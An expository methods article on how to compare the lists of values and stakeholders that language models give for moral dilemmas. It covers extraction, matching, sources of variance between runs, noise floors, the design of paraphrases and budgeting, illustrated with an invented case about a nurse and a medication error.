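# Comparing free-text lists of values and stakeholders produced by language models across runs and prompts

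## What is being compared, and why wording alone cannot settle it

A large language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that answers questions in ordinary prose. Given a moral dilemma, it can name the values at stake and the people the decision affects. Researchers collect these lists to learn which considerations a model's answers include and whether repeating or rewording the question changes them. Free-text lists are awkward to compare because two answers may express the same concern in different words or use the same word for different concerns.

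A *component* is one item in such a list. It can be a value, such as honesty; a constraint, which is a duty or right that limits what a person may do; or a stakeholder, which is a person, group or other entity whose interests the decision affects. The line between values and constraints roughly follows *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes between values (goods or ideals that people pursue), duties (obligations that people owe to others) and rights (claims that people hold against others). A *run* is one answer sampled from a model to one exact prompt. The same prompt sent twice will often produce two different texts, because a model normally chooses each next word partly at random.

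### Asking for a list, or extracting one

The simplest way to get a list is to ask a model for one. Sorensen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties relevant to each of 31,000 short situations. *DailyDilemmas* (2024), a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, uses a prompt that has the model list the direct and indirect parties to each action and the values for each party. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) gives a prompt that starts by having the model identify the key stakeholders and their emotions, needs, biases and social roles.

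The other way is to let the model reason freely, then have an *extractor*, which can be a person or a model, turn its free-text answer into a list of components. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the extractor on 308,210 conversations between Claude models and their users, and instructed it to sum up each value in one to four words. Some extractors work in stages. The one in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) first detects which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic human values a text contains, then marks whether the text endorses, discourages or merely discusses each. The prompts in *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) have a model identify moral values and protagonists before it decides whether a passage moralizes.

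Extracting lists from a model's ordinary answers stays closer to what a user would see than asking for the lists directly, but the two methods produce different lists. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) ran four models from three companies on 100 DailyDilemmas scenarios. Between 15% and 31% of answers named at most one party with a stake in the outcome when the models were given the usual instruction to think step by step. That fell to about 1% or less with a prompt that required them to list stakeholders, among other things. The longer prompt also made answers five to seven times as long, which left more room to mention people. But when Cooper and Velásquez tested the effect of each section of the prompt on one of the models, they found that the extra stakeholders came from the instruction to list them.

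So a party missing from an extracted list may be one that the model would have named on request. Values can differ similarly. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred the priorities of five models from short decisions and again from long arguments, and the two sets of priorities correlated only weakly. Those models were small and are now old, but anyone who compares a requested list with an extracted one should still expect them to differ, even if the model's views have not changed.

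### An invented example

In an invented case, a nurse finds that a colleague has made a medication error. The error did no harm, and the colleague asks her not to report it. Someone asks a language model three times which values and people are at stake. Runs A and B use the same prompt, while run C uses a paraphrased prompt, which is worded differently but meant to ask the same thing.

| | Run A | Run B (same prompt) | Run C (paraphrased prompt) |
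|---|---|---|---|
| Values | patient safety; honesty; loyalty to colleagues; professional duty | preventing harm to patients; truthfulness; compassion for the colleague; accountability | safety; transparency; loyalty; fairness; institutional trust |
| Stakeholders | the patient; the colleague; the nurse | patients; the colleague who made the error; the hospital | the patient and their family; the coworker; future patients; the hospital; the nursing profession |

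"Professional duty" is a constraint under the definitions above, but the model listed it among the values, and nothing in an ordinary prompt would prevent that.

### Different words for one concept

A *matcher* is the rule, model or person that decides whether two components count as the same. The simplest matcher is exact string matching, which counts two components as the same only if their characters are identical. The three lists of values give 56 pairs to check (16 between A and B, 20 between A and C, 20 between B and C), and none match. Among the stakeholders, the only match is "the hospital" in Runs B and C. "The patient" and "patients" do not match because one has an article and the other is plural.

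Lists with different wording can express much the same values. "Honesty" and "truthfulness" mean nearly the same thing, and "patient safety" and "preventing harm to patients" describe the same aim. People's wording varies too. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. People also use different terms for stakeholders. In the survey behind *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), respondents wrote "government", "Congress", "governors", "lawmakers" and "regulatory bodies" when saying who should act against the harms of generative AI in the media. The analysts then had to group these terms into one category.

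How much the wording varies also depends on the kind of component. GPT-4 produced 97,700 values for Sorensen and colleagues in only 4,200 distinct wordings, so each wording appeared about 23 times on average. Its 71,600 duties came in 12,800 wordings, which appeared fewer than six times each on average. A value is often a single noun, while a duty tends to be a whole phrase ("duty to maintain a professional relationship with your boss"), and phrases repeat less. Some of the extra variety among duties surely reflects differences in content. But exact matching would tend to make a model look less consistent about duties than about values even if it were equally consistent about both.

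A looser rule, which counts shared words, correctly joins "patient safety" to "safety" and "loyalty to colleagues" to "loyalty". But if it also ignores plurals, it wrongly joins "loyalty to colleagues" to "compassion for the colleague", which are different values. It still fails to match "honesty" with "truthfulness".

A person would also find it hard to say whether some pairs name the same value, such as "honesty" in Run A and "transparency" in Run C. A nurse whom nobody questions can keep quiet without lying, so honesty, read narrowly, allows her silence, while transparency requires her to speak up.

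### One word for different concepts

Run C lists "fairness" without explaining it. The word could mean impartiality, in which case the hospital should treat this error like anyone else's, which is a reason to report it. It could also mean desert, in which case the colleague did no harm and does not deserve a mark on their record, which is a reason to stay silent. If another run had used "fairness" in the opposite sense from Run C, exact matching would have scored a perfect match between a reason to report and a reason to stay silent.

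Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, separated these meanings from the start. Annotators who explained a judgment about justice chose among "deserved", "not deserved", "partial" and "not partial", or wrote a short explanation of their own. Huang and colleagues use "fairness" in yet another sense, to describe a reply that presents several perspectives on a controversial topic rather than who owes what to whom in the dilemma. They also found that the meaning of "autonomy" shifts with its setting, from an individual right to a matter of performance in work teams.

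Even a whole vocabulary can fail to identify a concept. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) discusses authority, a category in moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few broad families. Words typical of authority, such as "duty" and "disobey", also occur in talk about loyalty and in political talk with no moral point. The nurse's "professional duty" is similarly ambiguous, since it might refer to the hospital's rules or to what nurses owe one another.

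Both errors also occur in psychological questionnaires, and psychologists have names for them. *semanticfa* (2026), a software package for analysing questionnaires, defines a jingle fallacy as giving one name to scales that measure different things, and a jangle fallacy as giving different names to scales that measure the same thing. "Fairness" is a jingle, and "honesty" with "truthfulness" is a jangle. The terms are easy to confuse. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) uses "jangle" for studies that share a label such as "bias" but measure different things, which is a jingle as defined above.

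### Comparing meanings by number

To compare phrases by meaning rather than spelling, software can use an *embedding*, a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents a piece of text. The model that computes these numbers has learned to give similar numbers to texts with similar uses. Each text can be pictured as a point in a space, with "honesty" close to "truthfulness" and far from "the hospital", although no two of these share a content word. The closeness of two embeddings, usually measured by the angle between them, serves as a score of how similar the texts are in meaning.

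Sorensen and colleagues used such scores to remove repeated items from their own model's lists, and Huang and colleagues used embeddings to group 3,307 differently worded values into a hierarchy. But these scores vary by degree, so someone has to choose the cut-off at which two items count as the same. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes how Wulff and Mata used such scores to search 459 psychological scales for jingle and jangle fallacies. The results looked plausible, but the cut-off remained largely arbitrary.

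Embedding bare labels also doesn't solve the jingle problem, because the word "fairness" gets the same embedding whichever sense it had in the answer. *semanticfa* addresses this by comparing each pair of scales twice, once by their names and once by the questions they contain. For a list of values, the equivalent of those questions would be the sentence in which the model explained what it meant, if it was saved.

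### Four questions to keep apart

Two lists can agree in several senses. A computer can check without error whether the words match, but the nurse's case shows how little follows from the result. Checking whether the concepts match requires deciding what counts as one concept, and that decision has to cover which side of the dilemma a component supports. In the lists from Sorensen and colleagues' model, the same word and concept, "Safety", counts against driving at the maximum speed of the road but in favor of honking ten times at a driver who cuts in.

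An agreement statistic also has to allow for matches that occur by chance, because some values and stakeholders are very common. Huang and colleagues found "helpfulness" in 23.4% of the conversations they studied, so two unrelated conversations would both contain it about one time in eighteen. Similarly, almost any two lists about a hospital will mention patients.

The remaining question is whether a list reflects the answer it came from. Huang and colleagues report the results of two extraction prompts on one conversation about whether Islam permits currency trading. The main prompt, which covers values that the model demonstrates as well as those it declares, returned epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. The second, restricted to explicit statements, returned only epistemic humility and deference to expertise. Both lists may be correct under their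 own instructions, yet they differ even though the text is the same. Extractors also differ in how finely they divide values. The extractor that Nair and Wang used returned four values ("Respect for Personal Space", "Respect for Boundaries", "Respect for Property" and "Personal Autonomy") from one short argument about a friend who helps himself to your food, and a different extractor could reasonably have returned two.

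Even a perfect list of values and stakeholders describes only the text of a model's answer. Machidon and colleagues warn against treating a model's stated reasons as direct evidence of its internal reasoning.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists call a measurement *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it captures what the researcher set out to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which takes its scheme from Jacobs and Wallach, describes reliability as the stability of scores over time and splits validity into several kinds. Content validity means that the measure covers every relevant aspect of the concept, and convergent validity means that it correlates with other measures of the same concept.

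A measure can be reliable without being valid. Exact string matching gives zero for the three lists of values no matter who runs it, so it is perfectly reliable, but it is worthless as a measure of shared concepts. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, provide some evidence of validity but did not test how reliably their reviewers agreed with one another, a limitation they acknowledge. The reviewers examined the extractor's output on 80 conversations and found that it matched human judgment in 98.8% of cases, although approving a finished list is easier than writing the same list without seeing it.

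Some disagreement between runs is real, not a measurement error. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) report that models disagreed with their own verdicts in 4–13% of cases when the prompt was unchanged. The models chose from five possible verdicts, so differences in wording cannot explain this. People given a fixed vocabulary also differ. The human annotators in Machidon and colleagues picked from ten moral principles to explain why an action was wrong, and the overlap between their choices (shared principles divided by all principles either person picked) was 0.42. The overlap between models and humans was 0.35. A matcher that reports near-perfect agreement on open-ended lists should therefore raise suspicion.

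Agreement between runs is evidence only of the model's reliability. None of the three lists names the colleague's family, who would be affected if the colleague lost their job. If a hundred runs left the family out, the lists could agree closely and still have poor content validity.

*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI with social science methods, separates debates about a concept from debates about the instrument used to measure it. Whether honesty and transparency are one value is a question about the concept, and a nurse or an ethicist can debate it without knowing how the matcher works. Whether a given matcher applies the decision correctly must be tested, and researchers often leave that testing unfinished. *The Proxy Presumption* examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed computational measures of abstract social concepts. All 17 at least partly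 defined their concept, but only one fully checked its measure against an independent instrument.

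## Designing the runs so that sources of disagreement can be told apart

In the invented case of the medication error, Runs A and B used the same prompt, and Run C used a paraphrase of it. Runs B and C list the hospital as a stakeholder, but Run A does not. Because Runs A and B differ even with identical wording, the paraphrase may not explain why Runs A and C differ. The model may name the hospital about half the time with either prompt. Someone who had only Runs A and C could not tell whether the difference came from the paraphrase or from ordinary variation between runs.

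### Where a difference can come from

Even when the dilemma and the model stay the same, four things can make two lists look different. One is random sampling. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely one, but its answers can still vary. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, explain that parallel processing and low-precision arithmetic can shift the probabilities slightly between runs, which can change the answer when two are nearly tied.

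The wording of the prompt is another source of disagreement, and the extractor is a third. If the extractor is a model, it may find four values in an answer on one pass and three on the next. Switching to a different extractor model can matter more. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on several concepts, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. The rest came from the models. Those were numerical scores, so the percentage doesn't apply to lists, but switching extractor models can change lists too.

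The last source of disagreement is the matcher. If it matches "honesty" with "truthfulness" on one pass but not on the next, the agreement score changes even though neither list has changed.

Comparing one prompt with one other prompt mixes these sources of disagreement together. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) describes the same problem with yes/no questions. A model that answers "yes" both to "do you approve?" and to "do you oppose?" may favor the word "yes", the option printed first, or the affirmative verdict itself. Huang varied these factors independently for ten models. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased on the usual reversed-question test (−0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1). But it had a bias of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, which showed up only when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no".

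### A crossed design

A *crossed design* combines every level of one factor with every level of the others. For lists, that means putting every dilemma to the model in every wording, sampling several runs each time, and extracting each answer more than once. Suppose a pilot study uses the nurse's dilemma and 19 others, four wordings of the question, five runs per wording and two extractions per answer. That gives 400 answers and 800 lists, which allow these comparisons:

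| Comparison, within one dilemma | What can make the results differ |
|---|---|
| Two passes of the matcher over the same two lists | matcher |
| Two extractions from one answer | matcher, extractor |
| Two runs of one prompt | matcher, extractor, sampling |
| Two runs of different paraphrases | matcher, extractor, sampling, wording |

Each row adds one source of disagreement to the row above it, so the increase from one row to the next measures that source. The matcher's randomness is easy to remove by having it judge each pair of phrases once and reusing the saved decision everywhere, but its consistent mistakes will remain. A matcher that never joins "honesty" to "truthfulness" makes the same error in every row, so repeating the runs won't reveal it.

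To measure this, we can turn each list into a row of ones and zeros, with one column for every component that appears in any list for that dilemma. In the column for the hospital, Run A gets 0 and Runs B and C get 1. We can then count how often pairs of lists differ on a component. Suppose that, with the matcher's decisions saved, two extractions from one answer differ on 6% of components, two runs of one prompt on 20%, and two runs of different paraphrases on 26%.

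Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. For ones and zeros, the squared difference is 1 if the lists differ and 0 if they don't, so half of each disagreement rate is a variance. Subtraction does the rest:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 0.06 ÷ 2 | 0.03 | 23% |
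| Sampling | (0.20 − 0.06) ÷ 2 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Wording | (0.26 − 0.20) ÷ 2 | 0.03 | 23% |
| Total | 0.26 ÷ 2 | 0.13 | 100% |

On its own, 26% disagreement between paraphrases would suggest that the model is quite sensitive to wording. But 20 of those 26 points would have appeared if nobody had reworded anything. (With only four wordings the estimate for wording is rough, and in a real study it can even come out below zero by chance.)

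In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) split the variance in open-ended lists between model, prompt and repeated runs. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs per prompt. The choice of model explained 51% of the variance in the number of ideas, repeated runs 34% and the prompt 4%. For the ideas' originality, the prompt explained 36% and repeated runs 11%. These shares depend heavily on which feature of the lists a study measures, so researchers who want to know which values appear will need to calculate the shares for that feature themselves.

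### Identical repeats come first

The *noise floor* is the disagreement between repeated runs of the identical prompt. Researchers should measure it before they try any paraphrase, because the effect of a paraphrase is the disagreement it adds to the floor. A study with one run per prompt can't separate the two. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks that a language model scores, notes that such a design "cannot compute its own noise floor", and uses three runs instead. Barrie and colleagues, whose models assigned labels rather than writing lists, used 30 runs of a baseline prompt on up to 500 texts and recalculated agreement after each run to see when it settled. They measured paraphrases separately.

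The largest test of this kind on moral dilemmas is by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a model rewrite each dilemma in 11 ways, and four other models then gave 129,156 judgments on the rewrites. Some rewrites made surface changes, such as adding a sentence about the weather, while others changed the point of view, such as by retelling a first-person story in the third person. The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped after a rewrite, next to the share of unaltered dilemmas on which three identical runs disagreed.

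| Model | Surface changes | Point-of-view changes | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface changes fall largely within the noise, while point-of-view changes clearly exceed it. The second conclusion is safe, but the first is doubtful because the study measures noise and flips differently. A dilemma counts toward self-disagreement if any of three runs differs from the others, while a flip is a single new run that differs from the majority of three. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one, so if a model wavers between two verdicts, chance alone should produce flips at only one third to two thirds of the self-disagreement rate, or about 3% to 6% for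 the four models together. The observed flip rate of 7.5% is above that range, and only DeepSeek V3 falls within its own range. A study should therefore use the same statistic for the noise floor and the comparison. For lists, that means the average disagreement between pairs of runs, for both identical and paraphrased prompts.

The study also measured verdicts, each chosen from five labels. Two answers with the same label can name quite different values, and lists can differ in many more ways than labels can, so the 4–13% noise floor for verdicts can't be used as an estimate for lists. The dilemmas on which a model was least consistent with itself were also those where rewording most often changed its verdict. This pattern probably holds for lists too, so it makes sense to report the noise floor for each dilemma as well as the average.

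The study also shows what happens when only one side of a comparison uses an extractor. On 100 unaltered dilemmas, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models were asked to explain before giving a verdict, and 55.0% changed when the labels were removed and the models gave free advice. Free advice contains no label, so a classifier model had to infer one. On 59 test answers, chosen to include many ambiguous ones, the classifier matched the two human raters only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time, while the raters matched each other 67.8% of the time. Some of the 55.0% must come from the classifier, but this design can't be used to measure how much.

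### Instructions change how many items appear

Cooper and Velásquez tested a stakeholder-listing prompt that asks for five sections: a protagonist, the stakeholders, the consequences, the uncertainties and a decision. In a check on 30 of their 100 dilemmas with two of their four models, the models named an average of 2.67 stakeholders when given only the question, 3.08 when told to think step by step, and 5.13 when given the five-section prompt.

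They ran a verbose control to see whether length alone explained the increase. Its prompt asked for detailed reasoning from every relevant perspective and set a length limit that matched the longer five-section answers. Nearly all of the verbose answers named at least two stakeholders, but for three of the four models the five-section answers still named more, with a Cliff's delta of 0.79 to 0.90. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random answer from one group scores higher than one from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower, so the five-section answer named more stakeholders in about 90–95% of pairs (counting ties as half). For Grok 4.1 Fast the delta was only 0.14, but its verbose answers were longer than its five-section ones. The control used a single answer per dilemma, so it has no noise floor of its own, although noise is unlikely to produce gaps as large as those for the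 other three models.

They also removed one section of the prompt at a time, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 dilemmas with three answers each. Removing the stakeholder section gave a delta of −0.41 for the number of stakeholders, while removing any other section gave a delta between −0.17 and 0.17. Later versions of the prompt set a minimum of five stakeholders, then six, and Claude Haiku 4.5's average rose from 5.04 to 6.22 and then 6.57. GPT-5.4 nano, which already averaged 7.20, named no more than before. Those versions also differed in other ways.

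These counts depend on which judge model did the counting, and the two main judges gave the same count for only 55.7% of answers. The counts still make an informative contrast with the results of Haase and colleagues, whose prompts barely affected the number of ideas and were not designed to change it.

Differences in list length limit overlap. Run A names three stakeholders and Run C names five, so even with perfect matching, at most three of the five can be shared. Overlap also falls when each run reports only part of a longer list the model could have given.

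### Settings to fix and record

The first choice is whether to request a fixed number of items. "Name exactly five values" makes lists equally long, but pushes the model to pad a short list or cut a long one. An open request lets the length vary, which is better if the study also compares list lengths. Either is defensible as long as every paraphrase of the prompt uses the same one.

Temperature should normally match the setting at which people use the model. A temperature of zero hides uncertainty, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. A model split 51 to 49 between "honesty" and "transparency" would look completely certain. Haase and colleagues kept each provider's default settings because the same temperature affects different models differently. They also found that the reasoning setting matters,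 since the version of Qwen 3 that reasons before answering listed 30.1 ideas on average, compared with 48.3 for the version that doesn't.

Every prompt should ask for values and stakeholders in the same order, unless order is a factor under study, because a model that names values first may then choose stakeholders to fit them. When a model acts as the matcher, it's also worth shuffling the items it sees, since many of the models in Huang's yes/no tests favored an option because of its position.

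The record should include the model's exact version and the date of each call, although even these may not be enough. Cooper and Velásquez reran their step-by-step prompt on GPT-5.4 nano one day after the main experiment, using a subset of 30 dilemmas, and the model no longer gave any answers with fewer than two stakeholders. They think the provider had probably updated the model, though they couldn't rule out chance. If a researcher runs the original prompt on Monday and the paraphrases on Tuesday, an update between the two runs will look like an effect of wording. Mixing all the prompts in random order within each session prevents this.

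### Checking that a paraphrase asks the same question

Suppose the original prompt is "Which values and which people are at stake?" A fair paraphrase might be "What values are involved here, and who has something at stake?" But "What matters, and who could be harmed?" drops the explicit request for values and leaves out people who could only benefit. "List everyone affected" invites a longer list. If Run C's prompt had contained that phrase, the model would have been answering a different question, and its list of five stakeholders would be reasonable.

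Messing requires prompt variants to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method the same. Variants that ask for lists should also request the same number of items. Barrie and colleagues generate paraphrases with a separate model, so that the model under test doesn't write its own prompts, and their software also accepts variants that a person has edited.

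People then need to read the results, but their judgments can be unreliable. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, and both judged that every rewrite kept the core conflict. But when they looked for unintended changes, one reviewer flagged 19 rewrites and the other flagged 8. They agreed on 75 of the 100, so only one rewrite was on both lists. Their check supports the claim that the conflict stayed the same, but not that nothing else changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even the point-of-view rewrites may have altered morally relevant details such as social distance.

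Asking reviewers more specific questions should help. For each prompt, they can note separately whether it asks for values, whom it counts as a stakeholder, whether it suggests how many items to list, and whether it favors reporting the error. Including a few paraphrases that deliberately change the meaning tests whether reviewers notice. The reviewers should finish before anyone sees the model's lists. Otherwise, someone could reject paraphrases because they produced unusual lists, which would artificially raise agreement.

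### Spending a fixed budget

How to divide a budget of 400 answers depends on what the study wants to estimate. Suppose it wants the average share of lists that name an institution, such as the hospital, across dilemmas in general. Take the invented variances from above and add a variance of 0.10 between dilemmas. With one extraction per answer, sampling and the extractor together contribute another 0.10. A simplified version of Messing's formula, which treats the effect of each wording as specific to its dilemma, then gives:

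variance of the average = 0.10/D + 0.03/(D × P) + 0.10/(D × P × R)

D is the number of dilemmas, P the number of wordings and R the number of runs per wording. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error.

| Dilemmas | Wordings | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |

All three designs use 400 answers, but the one with the most dilemmas is almost four times as precise as the one with the fewest, and it still runs each prompt twice, the minimum for estimating a noise floor. Its weakness is that it has only two wordings. If a paraphrase shifts the lists for every dilemma in the same direction, only more wordings will reduce that part of the error.

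Messing's own results are consistent with this. On a multiple-choice test, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation guided by a small pilot. On a safety benchmark, where the choice of judge model was the largest source of variance, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Going to five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. For lists, the nearest equivalent of a second judge is a second extractor model. More dilemmas won't substitute for one because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* explains, adding test items doesn't reduce errors that come from how a particular judge treats a particular system.

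The calculation reverses when the question is whether wording changes the lists for one dilemma, such as the nurse's. Each wording then needs enough runs to distinguish it from others that differ only slightly. The reliability of the averages is B ÷ (B + L ÷ n), where B is the variance between wordings, L is the leftover variance per run, and n is the number of runs. Setting reliability to 0.80, a common target, gives the rule in *The Dice Roll Method* (Žatuchin, 2026) that the number of runs should be four times the leftover variance divided by the variance between the things being compared. With the invented numbers, that is 4 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03, or 13.3, which rounds up to 14 runs per wording.

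In Žatuchin's data on brand recommendations, five runs gave a reliability of 0.96 for telling 250 different questions apart, but only 0.27 for telling apart five versions of one question, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.52. These figures need some caution because the data come from Žatuchin's own research group, which has ties to a company that sells the method, and because the first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs that turned out to be based on synthetic data. The rule itself still follows from the definition of reliability, and a pilot can provide the variances needed to apply it.

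Extra runs also can't make up for having too few dilemmas when the conclusion is about dilemmas in general. Huang made 1.35 million calls but based each confidence interval on at most 18 dilemmas, because another thousand answers about the nurse wouldn't show how the model treats a different case.

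## Turning answers into comparable items

A matcher compares individual components, but a model's answer isn't neatly divided into them. Run C put "the patient and their family" on one line. In another run, the model might mention the hospital only in passing, or decline to name any values. Someone first has to turn the answers into lists, and the rules they follow can change the agreement score even when the answers and the matcher stay the same.

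### From an answer to a clean list

The extractor needs a rule for what belongs on the list, because the appearance of a moral word isn't enough. *The Moralization Corpus* contains 11,503 German passages that each include a word from a dictionary of morally loaded terms, such as "freedom" or "guilt". Annotators judged that only about a fifth of the passages used a moral value to support a demand. The rest only mentioned one, as in a report that researchers had collected data on child poverty. When five language models were given the same task, many of their false alarms came from words such as "duty" or "responsibility" in neutral descriptions and quotations. Without a rule, an extractor could list the hospital as a stakeholder because the nurse works there, or list "loyalty" because the answer mentioned it to dismiss it. A workable rule is to list only what the answer treats as a reason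 or as an affected party, and to copy the sentence that shows this.

The next step is to split compound items. Left whole, Run C's "the patient and their family" can't be matched correctly to Run A's "the patient". The effect shows up in the overlap, or Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either list. If the matcher doesn't pair the two phrases, the runs share only the colleague, which is 1 party of 7 (0.14). If it does pair them, the runs share 2 of 6 (0.33), but the family drops out of the comparison. Once the extractor splits the phrase, the runs share 2 of 7 (0.29), and the family counts as a party that only Run C named.

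A phrase should be split if an answer could sensibly include one half and leave out the other. An answer could easily mention the patient and leave out the family, so a phrase naming both should be split, while "checks and balances" should stay whole. Punctuation is a poor guide. The extraction prompt that Huang and colleagues used reserves commas for separating values, so "honesty and transparency" would come through as one item. Examples in the prompt don't guarantee consistent splitting either. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI systems, includes a prompt whose worked example lists women and ethnic minorities as separate groups of applicants. The response, about a system for screening job candidates, puts both groups on one line with disabled applicants, and "Labor unions / advocacy groups" on another.

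Splitting can create repeats within a list, and some models repeat items anyway. Suppose the matcher joins only the pairs in Runs A and B that mean nearly the same thing ("patient safety" with "preventing harm to patients", and "honesty" with "truthfulness"). The runs then share 2 of 6 values (0.33). If Run A had also listed "truthfulness", a matcher that uses each item only once would still find two matches, but out of 7 values (0.29). One that pairs both of Run A's words with Run B's "truthfulness" would count three matches out of 6 (0.50). The same standard should be used to judge whether two items are repeats within a list and whether they match between lists. Otherwise "honesty" and "transparency" might count as one value within Run A but two when Run A is compared with Run C.

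Each item then needs a short definition, taken from the sentence the extractor copied, to clarify ambiguous labels such as "fairness". If the answer doesn't explain the word, as in Run C, the right entry is "unexplained", because an extractor that has to supply a definition will make one up. Huang and colleagues' prompt has the extractor write two or three sentences of reasoning before it gives the labels, but their analysis uses only the labels, partly to protect the privacy of real users. A study of invented dilemmas doesn't have that privacy concern, so it could save the reasoning too.

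Polarity, meaning whether a component favors or opposes something, needs its own column. If an extractor shortens both "respecting autonomy" and "limiting autonomy" to "autonomy", the matcher will treat these opposites as identical. *The Moralization Corpus* labels each moral value with one of six pairs, such as care/harm or fairness/cheating, and keeps the two poles separate. Harm accounts for 22% of the labels and care for 16%, so writers invoked this concern more often through harm than through care. It also helps to record which choice a component supports, since two components can both favor loyalty but support different choices. Loyalty to a colleague favors silence, while loyalty to the profession may favor a report.

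An empty list is a result, and the record should distinguish it from a refusal and from a failed extraction. Huang and colleagues' extractor, which could answer "none", found no values on the model's side of 1.4% of conversations and on the user's side of 54.9%. Much of this gap comes from the instructions, which let the extractor infer the models' values but take the users' values only from explicit statements. Suppose that six of ten runs return the same list and four name no values. If the researcher drops the four, agreement looks perfect, although in 24 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, one run listed values and the other listed none.

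The same problem arises whenever a cleaning rule deletes items. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* reduced its proposals for action against each type of harm from an average of 48 to 23 through cleaning. One rule removed proposals that could not become policy, including one for families and friends to hold interventions for people addicted to AI content. This was reasonable for a study of policy, and the researchers examined the removed proposals separately, but a study of which stakeholders people think of would have lost families and friends. Huang and colleagues removed any feature that appeared in only one or a few conversations, again for privacy. In a comparison of runs, a rule like that would raise agreement by deleting the items on which runs differ most. Excluded items should therefore stay in the file with the reason for their exclusion.

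### How much each item should contain

After these steps an item can still be anything from a single word to a paragraph. Here are three ways to record honesty in the nurse's case, all invented:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | honesty |
| Label with a definition | honesty: giving a true answer if someone asks about the error |
| Values card | honesty: attend to *questions* about the error that the nurse could answer truthfully; *silences* that would leave the hospital with a false record; *chances* for the colleague to speak first |

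Labels are easy to produce and count, so they are practical for a collection as large as the one Huang and colleagues studied. A second word can preserve some context, as in "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy". But their prompt limits labels to four words, which is too few for many constraints. An extractor would probably shorten "duty to maintain a professional relationship with your boss" to "professionalism", which leaves out that the duty is to a particular person.

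A definition shows which sense of a word is meant but adds variation in wording. Two runs may both produce "honesty" with definitions that share hardly any words, so the matcher has to compare meanings. Definitions also tend to differ in detail, which can make one value look like two. A fixed template, such as one clause stating what the value requires and of whom, keeps the definitions comparable.

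In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed the *values card* to be precise enough to show whether two people hold the same value. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, and count only the things that matter to the person for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation, but only the intimate conversation belongs on a card. A card has a title, a short summary and a list of the things to attend to.

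Their example of three cards about honesty shows how the format can separate values that could all appear as "honesty" in a list of labels. On a card called "Epistemic Humility", the person attends to doubts about their own claims. On "Honest Exchange", they look for phrasings that others won't misread. On "Embodied Authenticity", they look for bodily sensations that show whether they mean what they are saying. None of the three is mainly about whether to report a colleague.

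To produce the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. About 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who began with a slogan. The researchers then used separate criteria to merge cards that expressed the same value, which left 85 values. The median participant took 15 minutes for the whole process, which also included comparing values.

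The evidence that people can express their values in this format is fairly good, but the format suits lists from language models less well. The interviewer draws on personal history, for instance by asking for a time when the person lived by the value. A model has no personal history, and a follow-up question may lead it to write new material that played no part in the original answer. An extractor can fill in a card from the answer alone only if the answer is long and specific.

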